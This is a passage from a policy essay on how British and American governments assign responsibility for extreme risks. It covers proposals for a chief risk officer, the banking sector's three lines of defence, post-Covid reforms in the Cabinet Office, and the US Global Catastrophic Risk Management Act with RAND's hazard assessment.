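| Ord: chief risk officer, 2021 | Assigns risks to ministers and holds them to account, with no stated penalty | Cabinet Secretary and the chair of an oversight committee | Manages, through departments |
| Ord and colleagues: National Extreme Risks Institute, 2021 | Nothing directly; it audits and recommends | Parliament | Judges and advises |
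| House of Lords: Office for Preparedness and Resilience, 2021 | Sets standards and audits departments against them | Parliament, through annual reports that ministers sign | Judges |
| Public Accounts Committee: chief risk officer, 2022 | Directs risk-management expertise, but not departments' plans | Not specified, though independent | Advises, and leads the risk profession |
| UK Covid-19 Inquiry: statutory body, 2024 | Nothing directly; governments would publish whether they accepted recommendations | Not specified; it would have its own statute | Judges and advises |

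Ord's chief risk officer is the only one in the table who could give a minister a task. This helps if the main problem is that nobody owns a risk. The officer could take a few weeks to make a minister responsible for the risk of a huge volcanic eruption, whereas an auditor could only keep reporting that nobody was. But if the minister then did a poor job, the officer would be in a weaker position to criticise, because the officer had chosen the minister and approved the plan. Ord's institute is partly meant to make up for this weakness.

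The House of Lords committee and the Inquiry avoided the problem by keeping their new bodies out of day-to-day management. A body with no part in a plan can criticise it freely but can improve it only by persuasion, so its influence depends on whether members of Parliament and journalists pay attention to a report about something that has not happened. Hallett's requirement to accept or reject advice in public would help, since ministers would have to take a position even when nobody was asking them about it.

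The new designs only partly follow the older ones. The officer in the House of Lords proposal has the title the OECD suggested in 2009, but does work much closer to that of the OECD's independent institute. The Public Accounts Committee's officer resembles the strategist the World Economic Forum described in 2007. The largest change is a larger role for Parliament. Most earlier proposals depended on the head of government to take an officer or institute seriously. Ord and colleagues wanted their institute to answer to Parliament, the House of Lords committee wanted annual debates there, and the Inquiry wanted an Act to protect its body. The later designs also separate managing risks from assessing them, which the World Bank's national risk board would have combined.

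Ord's working paper was also unusual in focusing on extreme risks. Competing proposals used broader categories, such as whole-system risks, which include extreme risks along with many lesser ones. A body with the broader remit would find it easier to show results, since some of the emergencies it covered would actually happen, but it could end up spending most of its time on those emergencies. Ord and colleagues wanted an institute that worked only on extreme risks for roughly this reason.

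### Where a company's risk officer gets authority

Ord and colleagues argued that a chief risk officer would bring the government into line with best practice in industry. The comparison depends on the source of a risk officer's authority, because the officer usually earns the company no money and does not run its main businesses. According to Ord, much of that authority comes from having two superiors, the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee, who is usually independent of management. If the chief executive ignores a warning, the officer can take it to the chair, and the board can overrule or replace the chief executive.

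Ord's oversight committee would copy the reporting line but not the power behind it, because nothing in his design would let the committee's chair dismiss a minister, change a budget or stop a policy. The nearest thing to a board in British government is the Cabinet, which consists largely of the ministers who run the departments, as if a company's board were made up of its division heads. Parliament is more independent and can hold ministers to account in public, but the governing party normally has a majority in the House of Commons and little wish to embarrass its own ministers.

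Companies also usually decide how much risk they will accept. The House of Lords committee explained that senior managers agree a "risk appetite", the level of risk an organisation will tolerate in pursuit of its objectives before acting to reduce it. A risk officer can then tell the board when a particular business has exceeded that level. Dr Adam Marshall, a former head of the British Chambers of Commerce, told the committee that government instead tends to concentrate on managing and eliminating risk. The National Audit Office found that government had not agreed a risk appetite when preparing for whole-system emergencies.

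Without an agreed limit, a government risk officer would have trouble showing that a plan was inadequate. Suppose a department had enough equipment for a pandemic that killed 200,000 people, but the officer thought it should prepare for one that killed two million. The officer could describe the danger, but politicians would have to decide how much to spend and how many deaths to risk. Ministers have good reasons not to publish how many deaths they would risk. Walport described a related imbalance among regulators, who get the blame if they fail to stop something harmful but not if they stop something that would have done good.

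The analogy with business does support a more modest claim. Marshall complained that ministers were not making a decision that companies make routinely, and a chief risk officer could press them to make it. An officer could also make the comparisons across departments that the World Economic Forum had wanted in 2007, even without a board to appeal to. The Public Accounts Committee's adviser could do both of these things as well as Ord's more powerful officer could.

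### The model's record in banks

Ord recommended the three lines of defence eight years after a parliamentary inquiry had severely criticised the model. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined British banks after a series of failures had cost taxpayers as much as £133 billion in cash at the peak of the rescue. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that the three lines, which regulators had actively encouraged banks to adopt, had "promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security" in many banks.

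The commission found that the model had blurred responsibilities and weakened accountability. Staff in risk, compliance and internal audit did not have the status to challenge the people making money. In much of the system, people followed procedures without using their judgement. Senior executives avoided blame by claiming not to have known about a problem or, if that was impossible, by claiming that everyone had taken part in the decision.

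Some of these weaknesses could easily appear in Ord's design. His office would have five Grade 7 policy officials, who are middle managers in the British civil service, to deal with the units in departments. They would have to question the work of much larger ministries, and it is hard to see why a senior official would give way to them unless the chief risk officer intervened personally. The institute would have one specialist for each subject, paid £49,700. Ord's insistence on a powerful officer addresses the problem at the top, but most disputes about a plan start lower down.

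The commission's own remedy, a "senior managers regime" that would define what each senior banker was responsible for, gives Ord more support. A speaker in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013) said this would create a chain of accountability and make it easier to punish or disqualify executives who performed badly. Ord's proposal to assign every risk to a named minister follows the same principle, and would make it difficult for ministers to say that a danger was somebody else's responsibility. The banking evidence therefore supports giving each risk one owner and counts against relying on several layers of checking. The parallel is incomplete because regulators can bar bank executives from the industry but cannot disqualify ministers.

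Defenders of the three lines mostly blame the way banks applied them. *Whose Line Is It Anyway*, by Daisley, McGuire and colleagues at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, argues that the philosophy behind the model is sound but that firms have adopted it half-heartedly, with predictably poor results. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Evolution reassessing our lines of defence* is more cautious. It concedes that perhaps no model fits every organisation, but argues that the three lines help people work out who is responsible for what, and that disagreements about this can be healthy. Neither group is neutral, since consultants sell advice on risk and internal auditors are one of the three lines.

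Bank staff who work with the model have mixed opinions of it. According to Risk.net's *The three lines of defence*, senior risk managers at a London conference called it both "perfect" and "hugely flawed", and sometimes the same person held both views. One difficulty was where to put specialists, such as cyber security staff, who did not clearly belong to any line. Another Risk.net article with the same main title quotes a senior risk manager at a large American bank who thought the model was about 80% implemented, up from 30% three or four years earlier. Supporters told Risk.net that a properly applied model could prevent serious misconduct such as unauthorised trading, while critics said it had still not changed attitudes enough among the staff who take the risks.

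The claim that the model works when firms apply it properly is hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor application. Even if the claim is true, it is not very encouraging for a government. Large banks have far more money for risk management than Ord's 48 posts would cost, and regulators press them to get it right, yet many still found the model hard to apply.

Interviews in Enterprise Risk (2020), the magazine of the Institute of Risk Management, help to explain why. Some interviewees said that staff in the operating units did not see themselves as a line of defence and just got on with their jobs. Risk specialists placed among them struggled to remain independent, and the central risk staff knew less about the business than the people they were supposed to oversee. Ord's risk ownership units would be in a similar position to the specialists. If they belonged fully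 to their departments, as he wanted, they would understand the work but might hesitate to report their own minister's failings to the chief risk officer.

Senior civil servants who would have had to work with a chief risk officer also worried about what the banking commission called diluted accountability. In January 2022 Alex Chisholm, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, told the Public Accounts Committee that a cross-government role could make it less clear who was responsible and encourage the heads of departments to shift responsibility to others, according to Civil Service World.

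## The case for keeping responsibility in departments

Chisholm's worry that department heads would pass on responsibility has influenced British policy ever since. Conservative and Labour governments have both accepted that departments need to be challenged more and that the Cabinet Office needs to be stronger, but have kept each risk with the ministry that runs the services concerned. The case for this is better than some critics in Parliament allowed. But it rests on senior officials' experience of government, and they gave no example of a chief risk officer weakening anyone's sense of responsibility.

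### What the officials argued

The fullest statement of the case is in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), from a hearing on 12 January. Chisholm appeared with Sir Chris Wormald, then the most senior official in the health department. Both were accounting officers, who answer personally to Parliament for their departments' spending. Wormald said the Treasury writes the rules on public money and tries to keep departments consistent, but he made the final decisions in his own department. If he made a bad one, he could not defend himself by telling MPs that the Treasury had told him to. He wanted risk to be handled the same way, with the centre setting common standards and somebody in each department who could not pass on the blame.

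A chief risk officer might give the person responsible for a risk in a department an excuse to neglect it. Civil Service World quotes Chisholm describing the attitude he feared: "I don't need to worry about risk, it's somebody else's problem". Suppose hospitals ran out of protective equipment after a risk officer had approved the health department's plan. The department could say it had followed an approved plan, and the officer could say that the department ran the stockpile. Wormald told the committee it would be "tremendously convenient" for him if someone else were accountable for all his risks, but he did not think MPs should want that.

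The officials' other main argument was that experts should judge the risks in their own fields. Wormald wanted the prime minister to hear whether a new virus will cause a pandemic from the chief medical officer, who takes personal responsibility for the judgement. He did not want someone with no training in epidemiology to overrule it. Chisholm pointed out that the national risk register contained about 130 risks, and thought nobody could be an authority on nuclear accidents, floods and terrorism at once. Wormald added that government accounts for about 40% of the economy, and guessed that the biggest bank accounted for 0.1%. He doubted that anyone could do for the whole of government what a risk officer does for a bank.

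Hillier replied that the chief scientific adviser also covers many subjects, and that people may have thought that job was impossible until somebody did it. This is a good answer to the objection about knowledge, because a risk officer would not need to know more about viruses than the chief medical officer. The officer would only need to know enough to notice that nobody had asked the education department what it would do if schools closed.

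Wormald and Chisholm were more persuasive about where resilience comes from. The economic ministries had planned less thoroughly for a pandemic than the health department, but in 2020 they had a scheme to support employment running about three and a half weeks after the lockdown. Chisholm credited the government's digital systems, and recalled officials processing about 140,000 benefit claims online in one evening. Hillier objected that the government had bought those systems for ordinary reasons, not to prepare for an emergency. Her objection supports the officials' case, because it suggests that a service's resilience depends largely on the people who run it every day, and that an officer in the Cabinet Office cannot do their work for them.

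The argument is much weaker for the most extreme risks. A tax authority that works well in normal times will probably also work well in a recession. But no British ministry runs a service for feeding the country after a volcanic eruption has ruined harvests worldwide, so leaving that risk with its current department protects no everyday expertise.

Shaun Bailey, an MP on the committee, cited the vaccine programme as evidence for centralisation, since one taskforce had bought vaccines for the whole country with great success. Wormald thought the example supported both sides, because the government had centralised the work, but outside the Cabinet Office, and had given specialists the money and freedom to do it.

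### Where the two sides agreed

The disagreement was narrower than it sounded. Wormald called it "absolutely essential" for somebody to challenge departments on risks that cross their boundaries, and Chisholm said government could use more external challenge. But both objected to an officer who would own or manage individual risks. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, another member of the committee, said with some exasperation that he wanted an adviser who would leave the accounting officers' responsibilities alone. Hillier had confused matters by talking about who could tell an accounting officer "what to do", a phrase she partly withdrew when Wormald objected.

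The officials were therefore arguing partly against a job the MPs did not want to create. Their objection is stronger against Ord's more powerful officer, although Ord also wanted departments to keep responsibility.

In March 2022 the committee complained that officials had shown "a lack of understanding" of the role, according to Markson. It said that nobody held an overall view of whole-system risks, made sure every department was ready for them, or pressed departments to improve where they fell short. A department cannot do these jobs for itself, however well it knows its own services. Chisholm's fear of creating a second owner is compatible with the committee's complaint that nobody supervised departments. In most of its later reforms, the government has tried to provide that supervision without appointing the officer.

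Hargreaves told the same hearing that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat already did much of what the MPs described. He was also planning a pilot that year in which officials would assess departments' emergency plans more independently, much as a separate government body reviewed major projects. He said this would achieve what the committee wanted without making one person responsible.

### The reforms of 2022

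The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) answered the House of Lords committee on 17 March. Ministers agreed with the principle of stronger accountability but postponed any decision on a chief risk officer or an Office for Preparedness and Resilience. They wanted to wait for a review of crisis capabilities and for the Covid-19 Inquiry, which did not report on preparedness until July 2024. They repeated Chisholm's concern, warning against "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk".

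The government had already met one of the Lords committee's requests, which was for a group of ministers to oversee resilience before the next NSRA. It had set up a new subcommittee of the National Security Council, the prime minister's committee on security. The subcommittee let ministers settle disputes between departments but did not give them an independent account of how ready those departments were.

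The first new post was Head of the Government Risk Profession. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minute*, the government agreed with the Public Accounts Committee's recommendation of a chief risk officer, and had already implemented it by appointing someone to this post, starting in May 2022. The head would train risk specialists, improve the risk reports that went to the civil service's board, and help departments share information.

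This was hardly the officer the committee had asked for. Markson reported that the government had already decided to create the post after an earlier review of pandemic procurement. The new head could fill a real gap by improving risk management in every department. But departments kept responsibility for national emergencies, including ministers' decisions about how much risk to tolerate, so the government still had no shared view of how much preparation was enough. Ministers seem to have recognised that something was missing, because in the same reply they promised to consider a separate chief adviser on civil emergencies.

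In September 2022 the Cabinet Office split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat into a Resilience Directorate, for long-term preparation, and a COBR Unit, for immediate crises. Hargreaves's evidence in January that the secretariat was designed for emergencies lasting two or three weeks helps to explain why. He said Covid-19 had gone on so long that the government needed a separate taskforce. The split gave some officials time to think about the next disaster while their colleagues dealt with the current one, but it gave them no new authority over other ministries.

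That December the government announced a Head of Resilience, who would set guidance, promote good practice and encourage departments to meet common standards. This addressed the complaint that nobody prompted departments to improve, but the Head could only persuade them, and was a Cabinet Office official rather than an outsider.

Critics were not satisfied. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), a member of the committee that had proposed the new office said that governments find independent challenge hard to accept but need it to avoid complacency and groupthink. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness used the example of a novel pathogen to argue that somebody with real power outside the responsible department should oversee its work, and that independent experts who answer to Parliament should scrutinise both the department and its overseer. A later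 Public Accounts Committee inquiry into extreme weather, covered by About Manchester, still found that the government's approach to risks that affect the whole of society lacked robust leadership, oversight and urgency.

### A second owner for the largest risks

The government made further concessions in January 2025, when it responded to the Covid-19 Inquiry. Ministers rejected Hallett's proposal for a statutory body and kept the lead department system, but agreed that the centre needed a "stronger and more directive role", according to an update from the UK Government (2025). The Cabinet Office would now co-lead every whole-system risk with the department already responsible for it.

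In a national power cut, for example, the energy department is meant to concentrate on restoring supply with the company that operates the electricity system. The health department would look after hospitals, the education department would look after schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them all and get decisions from ministers. The government said it kept the lead department's role because the department knows the industry and has the legal and financial tools to influence it. If the Cabinet Office duplicated that work, companies would not know which ministry to talk to.

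The Cabinet Office wrote an internal operating plan for each catastrophic risk, the government's term for the whole-system risks with the greatest impact. Each plan sets out in advance who would do what, which data they would need, and the approximate thresholds at which the Cabinet Office would take over the response. Officials also compared existing plans to look for gaps where one failure would cause another. For some of the largest risks, a board chaired jointly by officials from the Cabinet Office and the lead department examines the plans for individual sectors and can refer problems to ministers.

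These changes largely address the Public Accounts Committee's complaint. Someone at the centre of government now has the job of looking at all the effects of a pandemic or a power cut and pressing departments to deal with them. But the plans are internal, so Parliament and outside experts can't easily tell whether the thresholds are sensible or whether a department has done its part.

The reform also weakens the original argument against a chief risk officer. Chisholm had warned that making a second person responsible for a risk would let the first one relax. Lead departments share responsibility for the largest risks with the Cabinet Office, so they have the same temptation to relax. The government evidently decided that clear written roles could control this problem. If they can, they could probably control it with a chief risk officer too.

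The government published its Resilience Action Plan on 8 July 2025. The plan has three aims: to assess continuously how resilient the country is, to help the public and businesses prepare, and to strengthen the public services that respond to emergencies. The first aim addresses the lack of an overall view most directly. Ministers also promised to make an annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience, and on that basis they declared closed the Inquiry's recommendation for regular published reports. An annual statement is weaker than the public replies to independent advice that Hallett wanted, because the minister can choose which weaknesses to mention.

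Later that year the Cabinet Office reversed the 2022 split by merging the two units into the COBR Directorate. This prompted a parliamentary question about who was now responsible for carrying out the action plan. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 13 January that the new directorate was (Jarvis, 2026, *Emergencies*). He said that every stage of crisis management would now report to a single director, and that this suited the department's wish for a smaller and more strategic centre.

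Having one director makes it clearer who is responsible, and people who have just handled an emergency can apply what they learned to the next plan. But the merger may bring back the problem the split was meant to solve, because the director in charge of responding to current emergencies also has to find time for disasters that may not happen for a century. In the year to June 2026, according to the Cabinet Office, the government used response structures supported by COBR for drought, heatwaves, three winter storms, terrorist attacks in Manchester and London, a meningitis outbreak in Kent, the evacuation of British nationals after a hantavirus outbreak on a ship, and the effects of war in the Middle East.

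### The panels that replaced a statutory body

Ministers declined to create the statutory body Hallett had proposed, but they accepted her view that the government needed more independent scrutiny of its plans for whole-system emergencies. They pointed to existing scrutiny by the National Audit Office, the Public Accounts Committee and the experts who reviewed the NSRA. They also promised that the UK Resilience Academy, a government training organisation, would convene new panels of experts to examine each whole-system risk in turn. Each panel would have a chair from outside government, and its members would read the plans and interview officials. The government would publish the panels' conclusions and what it had done in response, unless the material was too secret.

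On paper this includes much of what Hallett wanted. The panels would judge plans without managing them, and ministers would have to reply in public. But unlike a statutory body, the panels would have no legal protection, so a future government could drop them without asking Parliament. The Cabinet Office also instructs the academy to convene the panels, and it co-leads every risk they would examine, so it would choose when outsiders looked at its own work.

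The table compares what the government promised in July 2025 with what the Cabinet Office reported a year later.

| Promise | Original date | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot of an independent panel | Second half of 2025 | Held in December 2025 |
| Full programme of panels | April 2026 | Not yet launched |
| Published conclusions, with the government's response | After the panels' reviews | None reported |
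| Minimum expectations for lead departments | End of 2025 | Due in autumn 2026 |
| Red team to test the government's assessment of its response capabilities | Early 2026 | Completed for all 23 capabilities, in an internal assessment |
| Review of the NSRA's methods | To begin in late 2025 | Under way, with changes from 2027 |

The only confirmed work by a panel is therefore the pilot. In April 2026 a parliamentary question asked which plans the UK Resilience Academy had scrutinised over the previous year. Jarvis (2026), in *UK Resilience Academy*, did not name any. He said the pilot had taken place in December and its lessons would inform the full programme. In its July report, the Cabinet Office does not identify the risk the pilot covered or the experts who took part. It says the programme will produce recommendations, but does not repeat the promise to publish conclusions.

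On 2 June, in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), a minister listed "independent expert panel reviews" as part of an extensive programme for checking how well prepared the government was. The phrase may refer to the expert groups that review the NSRA, five of which were working by July 2025. Those groups challenge the government's estimates of how likely and how damaging a risk is, but Hallett was more concerned with whether anyone independent had checked the plans for dealing with it.

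A delay of a few months is not unusual for a new programme, and learning from a pilot first may be sensible. But the Inquiry had wanted a temporary independent body in place by July 2025. A year after that date, under the arrangements made in place of that body, no outsider had published an assessment of any of the government's whole-system plans. The late guidance for lead departments makes this worse. It was supposed to describe the minimum each department should do, and without it a panel would find it harder to criticise a department.

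The red team, which the Government Office for Science supported, is a more substantial achievement. It challenged officials' assumptions about whether the country could cope with the reasonable worst-case scenarios. The Blackett panel had recommended this kind of challenge in general terms in 2012. Because the assessment is internal, it can be blunt, but nobody outside government can use it to press a minister to act.

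### Who answers for a risk that no department owns

Officially, each risk in the NSRA has a lead department. Where a disaster would have serious effects across many policy areas, the Cabinet Office now shares the responsibility. It also leads the overall response to severe weather, according to a minister quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026) in June, and passes the Met Office's forecasts to the departments that plan for the effects. If officials cannot agree, they can take the problem to the National Security Council's resilience committee, which the prime minister set up in July 2024.

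A risk left out of the assessment has no owner until someone assigns one. The COBR Directorate monitors new dangers and chooses which to prioritise, so in practice its director is the official most clearly answerable for spotting a gap. Responsibility is more spread out among ministers. By July 2026 the security minister, Dame Angela Eagle, was dividing her time between the Home Office and the Cabinet Office, while the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister was convening the meetings on resilience. No published arrangement makes a particular person responsible for finding a budget for a danger that every department has ignored.

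Existential risks were in roughly this position in 2022. At the January hearing, Clifton-Brown asked Hargreaves whether the government looked at the dangers in Ord's book on the subject. Hargreaves knew of no work on these risks as a group. He thought they needed a global response, and that the government could do more by starting a public debate than by giving them precise entries in the risk register. He said academics and businesses were discussing the risks from AI, but there was no programme of work on them. Britain now has an AI Security Institute, which Eagle said was dealing with AI-enabled cyber threats, so at least one of those dangers has specialists working on it. International cooperation is necessary, but somebody in the British government still has to decide what Britain should contribute.

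Eagle and Hargreaves defended the whole system before the new House of Lords National Resilience Committee on 16 July 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Eagle opposed having a minister who worked only on resilience. She argued that risks increasingly overlap with crime, terrorism and hostile states, so a minister who covers several of these areas can see more. She also thought that a separate emergency agency would have to prepare for every kind of emergency without specialist knowledge of any of them. Hargreaves said that preparation had to follow "the grain" of how the country is normally run, because officials would otherwise treat it as someone else's task. He cited the Cabinet Office's shared ownership of the largest risks to show that the government was willing to change the model when necessary.

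The National Resilience Committee was not persuaded by the case for keeping responsibility in departments. In *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November, it said that the government "appears complacent" and that most plans still dealt with one emergency at a time. It recommended a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience, with a Chief Resilience Officer at the rank of permanent secretary (National Resilience Committee, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026). The government had already begun to appoint five Chief Resilience Officers, but they work in local areas such as Cumbria and Greater Manchester.

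The proposed rank matters more than the title. In 2022 Hillier told Hargreaves that, whatever his personal influence, he would find it hard to tell the head of another department what to do. A director, two grades below a permanent secretary, again leads the COBR Directorate. A Chief Resilience Officer would have the same rank as the heads of departments, and a minister in the Cabinet could take up an unresolved dispute with the chancellor. Neither would be independent of the government, so even if ministers accepted the committee's advice, they would still need the panels, or something like them, to check the work.

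## The case for a legal duty to assess and plan

The British debate is mostly about who should be responsible for extreme risks. The US Congress instead passed a law that sets out what the government must do about them, whoever is in office. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 as a small part of the defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. It calls for an assessment of the dangers and a plan to keep American civilians alive in a catastrophe. The assessment came out about ten months late. Almost four years after the Act passed, there is no public sign of the plan.

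The Act's supporters wanted somebody to look at all the dangers together. In *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, Carson and Rogers, both former members of Congress and Rogers a former chair of the House intelligence committee, pointed out that the health department prepared for pandemics, NASA tracked asteroids and the State Department worked on arms control, each with its own priorities, money and sense of urgency. They wrote that the government had never made a coordinated assessment of global catastrophic risks and had no plan for dealing with them. They also wanted the government to review its arrangements for continuity of government, such as bunkers and emergency communications, which they called the country's "last line of defense". In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the Federation of American Scientists added that any plans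 would need regular updates and tests, which it expected an interagency task force to see to.

### What the Act requires

The Act gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster relief. Under the U.S. Code, they must work with senior officials from 16 other parts of the government, including the Treasury and NASA. The Secretary must then report to four congressional committees by December 2023 and every ten years after that.

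The report must include experts' estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, analyses of the most worrying threats, and a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones. It must also include a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The Secretary must explain what limits the assessment, and whether more research, money or legal powers would help.

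The planning duty builds on the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which set out how federal agencies work together. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, for example, guides the response to incidents that need several agencies. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to add an annex to each plan with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe: food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health care, and public safety.

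Planners must assume that several layers of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are badly damaged or barely functioning, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise can't help much. A normal American disaster plan relies on help from the armed forces and on working infrastructure and governments. The strategy would be useful whether a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption had caused the damage, so officials can write it without first estimating how likely either one is.

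The strategy is less suited to a catastrophe that affects the whole world. The Act's definition of a "catastrophic incident" includes any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage in an area, so a severe earthquake could qualify. Officials are also supposed to arrange relief supplies from allied countries. That would help after an earthquake in California, but allies might have nothing to spare if harvests failed everywhere.

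FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of adding the annex, and the Secretary must report the lessons to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for adding the annex, so if officials never add it, the later deadlines never apply. The Act also provides no money, contains no penalty for failing to do the work, and gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

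### What Congress removed from the bill

The original U.S. Senate bill, S. 4488, was considerably stronger. Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2022.

| | S. 4488 as introduced | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The President, with an interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of FEMA |
| Assessment | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years |
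| Early warning and intelligence | A review of how well they work | Not required |
| Continuity of government | A report within 180 days of the assessment, with a budget proposal | Not required |
| Strategy for civilians | Within a year, and open to the public | No deadline and no duty to publish |
| Implementation plan | Within 90 days of the strategy | Not required |
| Exercise | Includes states and owners of infrastructure | FEMA chooses who takes part |

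The first change probably matters most. A president can settle a dispute between the defence and health departments, but the Secretary of Homeland Security only has the same rank as their heads. British critics had the same worry about officials in the Cabinet Office. A representative of the President would have co-chaired the interagency committee, giving it some authority over departments with other priorities.

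A Senate committee approved an amended version in August 2022. According to the U.S. Senate report on the bill, this version turned the separate strategy into annexes and added the ten-year cycle, but still put the President in charge and kept the interagency committee, the continuity report and the duty to publish the strategy. The final law dropped all four of these provisions but kept the ten-year cycle. The cycle was an improvement because the original bill would have required only one assessment, which the next administration could have forgotten.

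### How RAND assessed the risks

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The report, published in October 2024 to inform FEMA's response to the Act, includes a note that its results are not necessarily the department's view.

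Congress had asked for likelihoods, but several of these disasters have no useful record of past frequency. Catastrophes caused by AI would be entirely new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and extreme climate change depends on processes that scientists do not understand well. Willis and colleagues doubted that surveys of experts would make up for the missing record, because the experts have so little evidence. They also thought that ranking such different dangers by probability would be more misleading than informative.

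They therefore asked the same questions about each hazard: how the disaster could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. The four kinds of harm they counted were deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people but brought civil society to a halt could still count as a catastrophe.

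This approach is useful for finding ways to intervene. Willis and colleagues illustrated it with a severe solar storm, which can damage electricity grids. Operators could switch equipment off when warned, and governments could stockpile food for the repair period and transformers, which take a long time to make. None of this requires an exact probability. But the approach would be much less helpful to a budget official dividing a fixed sum between AI and pandemics.

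| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Unstable societies, people losing control of their future, and worse risks from other hazards | Very little data or rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | 30 metres across: every 100 years; 300 metres: every 100,000 years; 3 km: every 10 million years | Devastation of a city, a country or the world, according to size; possible extinction from the largest | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
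| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones; possible extinction | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C is likely; more than 4°C has a chance below 1% | Regional catastrophes at 2°C, and potentially worse above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, poor for tipping points | Increasing |
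| Pandemics | Natural pandemics are becoming more likely | Mass illness and death, with economic and social disruption | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.0067% a year, or about once in 15,000 years | Ecosystem damage, leading to deaths and unstable societies | Clear that eruptions happen, but limited on when, where and with what global effects | Constant |

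Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, these rates give a chance of about one in 500 for a supereruption and about three in a million for a 3 km asteroid impact. The asteroid could do more damage, but the supereruption is several hundred times more likely. Governments have nevertheless prepared more for asteroids. They track them, and NASA has tested one way of deflecting them, while Willis and colleagues found no organised international effort to monitor supervolcanoes and no credible way to prevent an eruption.

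Other estimates are much harder to use. An estimate ranging from negligible to 80% gives little guidance on how much to spend on preventing a nuclear war. The climate figure is far below Ord's 5% for more than six degrees of warming, although the two estimates may cover different periods.

The assessment did not cover everything Congress wanted. The researchers' tasks did not include the combined 30-year estimate, and they studied six hazards instead of drawing up a comprehensive list. They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to increase, but without a combined estimate, the next assessment will have no baseline.

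Willis and colleagues recommended more comprehensive assessments, a coordinated programme of federal research, and more international cooperation. They thought FEMA and other agencies could use familiar methods to start organising responses to small asteroids, stronger hurricanes and the local effects of an eruption. Global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control would need new kinds of response and stronger institutions. They advised governments to write plans where the evidence was adequate, and otherwise to choose strategies that would work reasonably well in many futures. The Act does not make planning depend on the evidence in this way. Officials can plan how to distribute water without electricity before anyone knows whether a war or a cyberattack is more likely to cause the blackout.

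Pielke praised the assessment as an excellent starting point. He concluded that climate change was not an existential risk and described its risks as local and regional, not global. That description goes further than the evidence he quoted, which was about individual ways climate change does harm, not several at once. Willis and colleagues thought that more than 4°C of warming could be catastrophic, and they placed crossing major climate thresholds among the dangers with the widest reach. The neglect of supervolcanoes fits Pielke's point about unfamiliar dangers well, but the assessment mostly avoids comparing probabilities, so it can't show which neglected danger is the greatest.

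### The missing annexes

There appears to be no public record of FEMA adding the annexes or holding the exercise. The annexes may still exist, because FEMA keeps some operational plans and annexes off public systems for security reasons. Congress made this harder to check when it dropped the duty to publish. But the strategy is supposed to include campaigns to tell people which services will be available in a catastrophe, and an entirely secret annex could hardly do that.

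FEMA's latest National Level Exercise, a large drill for federal, state and private organisations, began in April 2026. It is unclear whether the drill is connected to the Act. According to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service found that the government had no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises, and that several agencies ran their own without coordinating. The Act would partly correct this by requiring a written report after its exercise, but the deadline for that report also depends on the annex.

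### The 2025 order and the risk register

In March 2025 President Donald Trump set up a separate process through the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which made it federal policy for states, local governments and individuals to take a larger part in preparing for disasters. The order called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days, by June 2025, and a National Risk Register within 240 days, by November 2025. It did not mention the Act, which remained in force.

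The planned register has one clear advantage over the Act's assessment, because its results are meant to inform federal budget priorities. But its scope is narrower, since it is to quantify only "natural and malign" risks to national infrastructure, related systems and their users. That wording includes hurricanes and terrorist attacks but not an accidental laboratory leak or a malfunctioning AI system, which are neither natural nor malign. Requiring numbers also favours hazards with a long record, and RAND had just found that some of the most serious hazards have no such record.

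The White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) in June, a year late. It promises to base decisions on realistic assessments "rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". It does not mention pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids or supervolcanoes, and it treats AI as a source of national strength. It also describes the risk register as still to be implemented, seven months after the register was due.

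Some of the strategy is compatible with the Act. The White House wanted the federal government to concentrate on events that no state can manage alone, which would include a nuclear war or a supereruption. Both texts also encourage households to prepare. But the Act directs planners to assume that the states have largely stopped functioning, and giving states more responsibility does not help in that situation unless federal officials also plan for it.

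### Upheaval at FEMA

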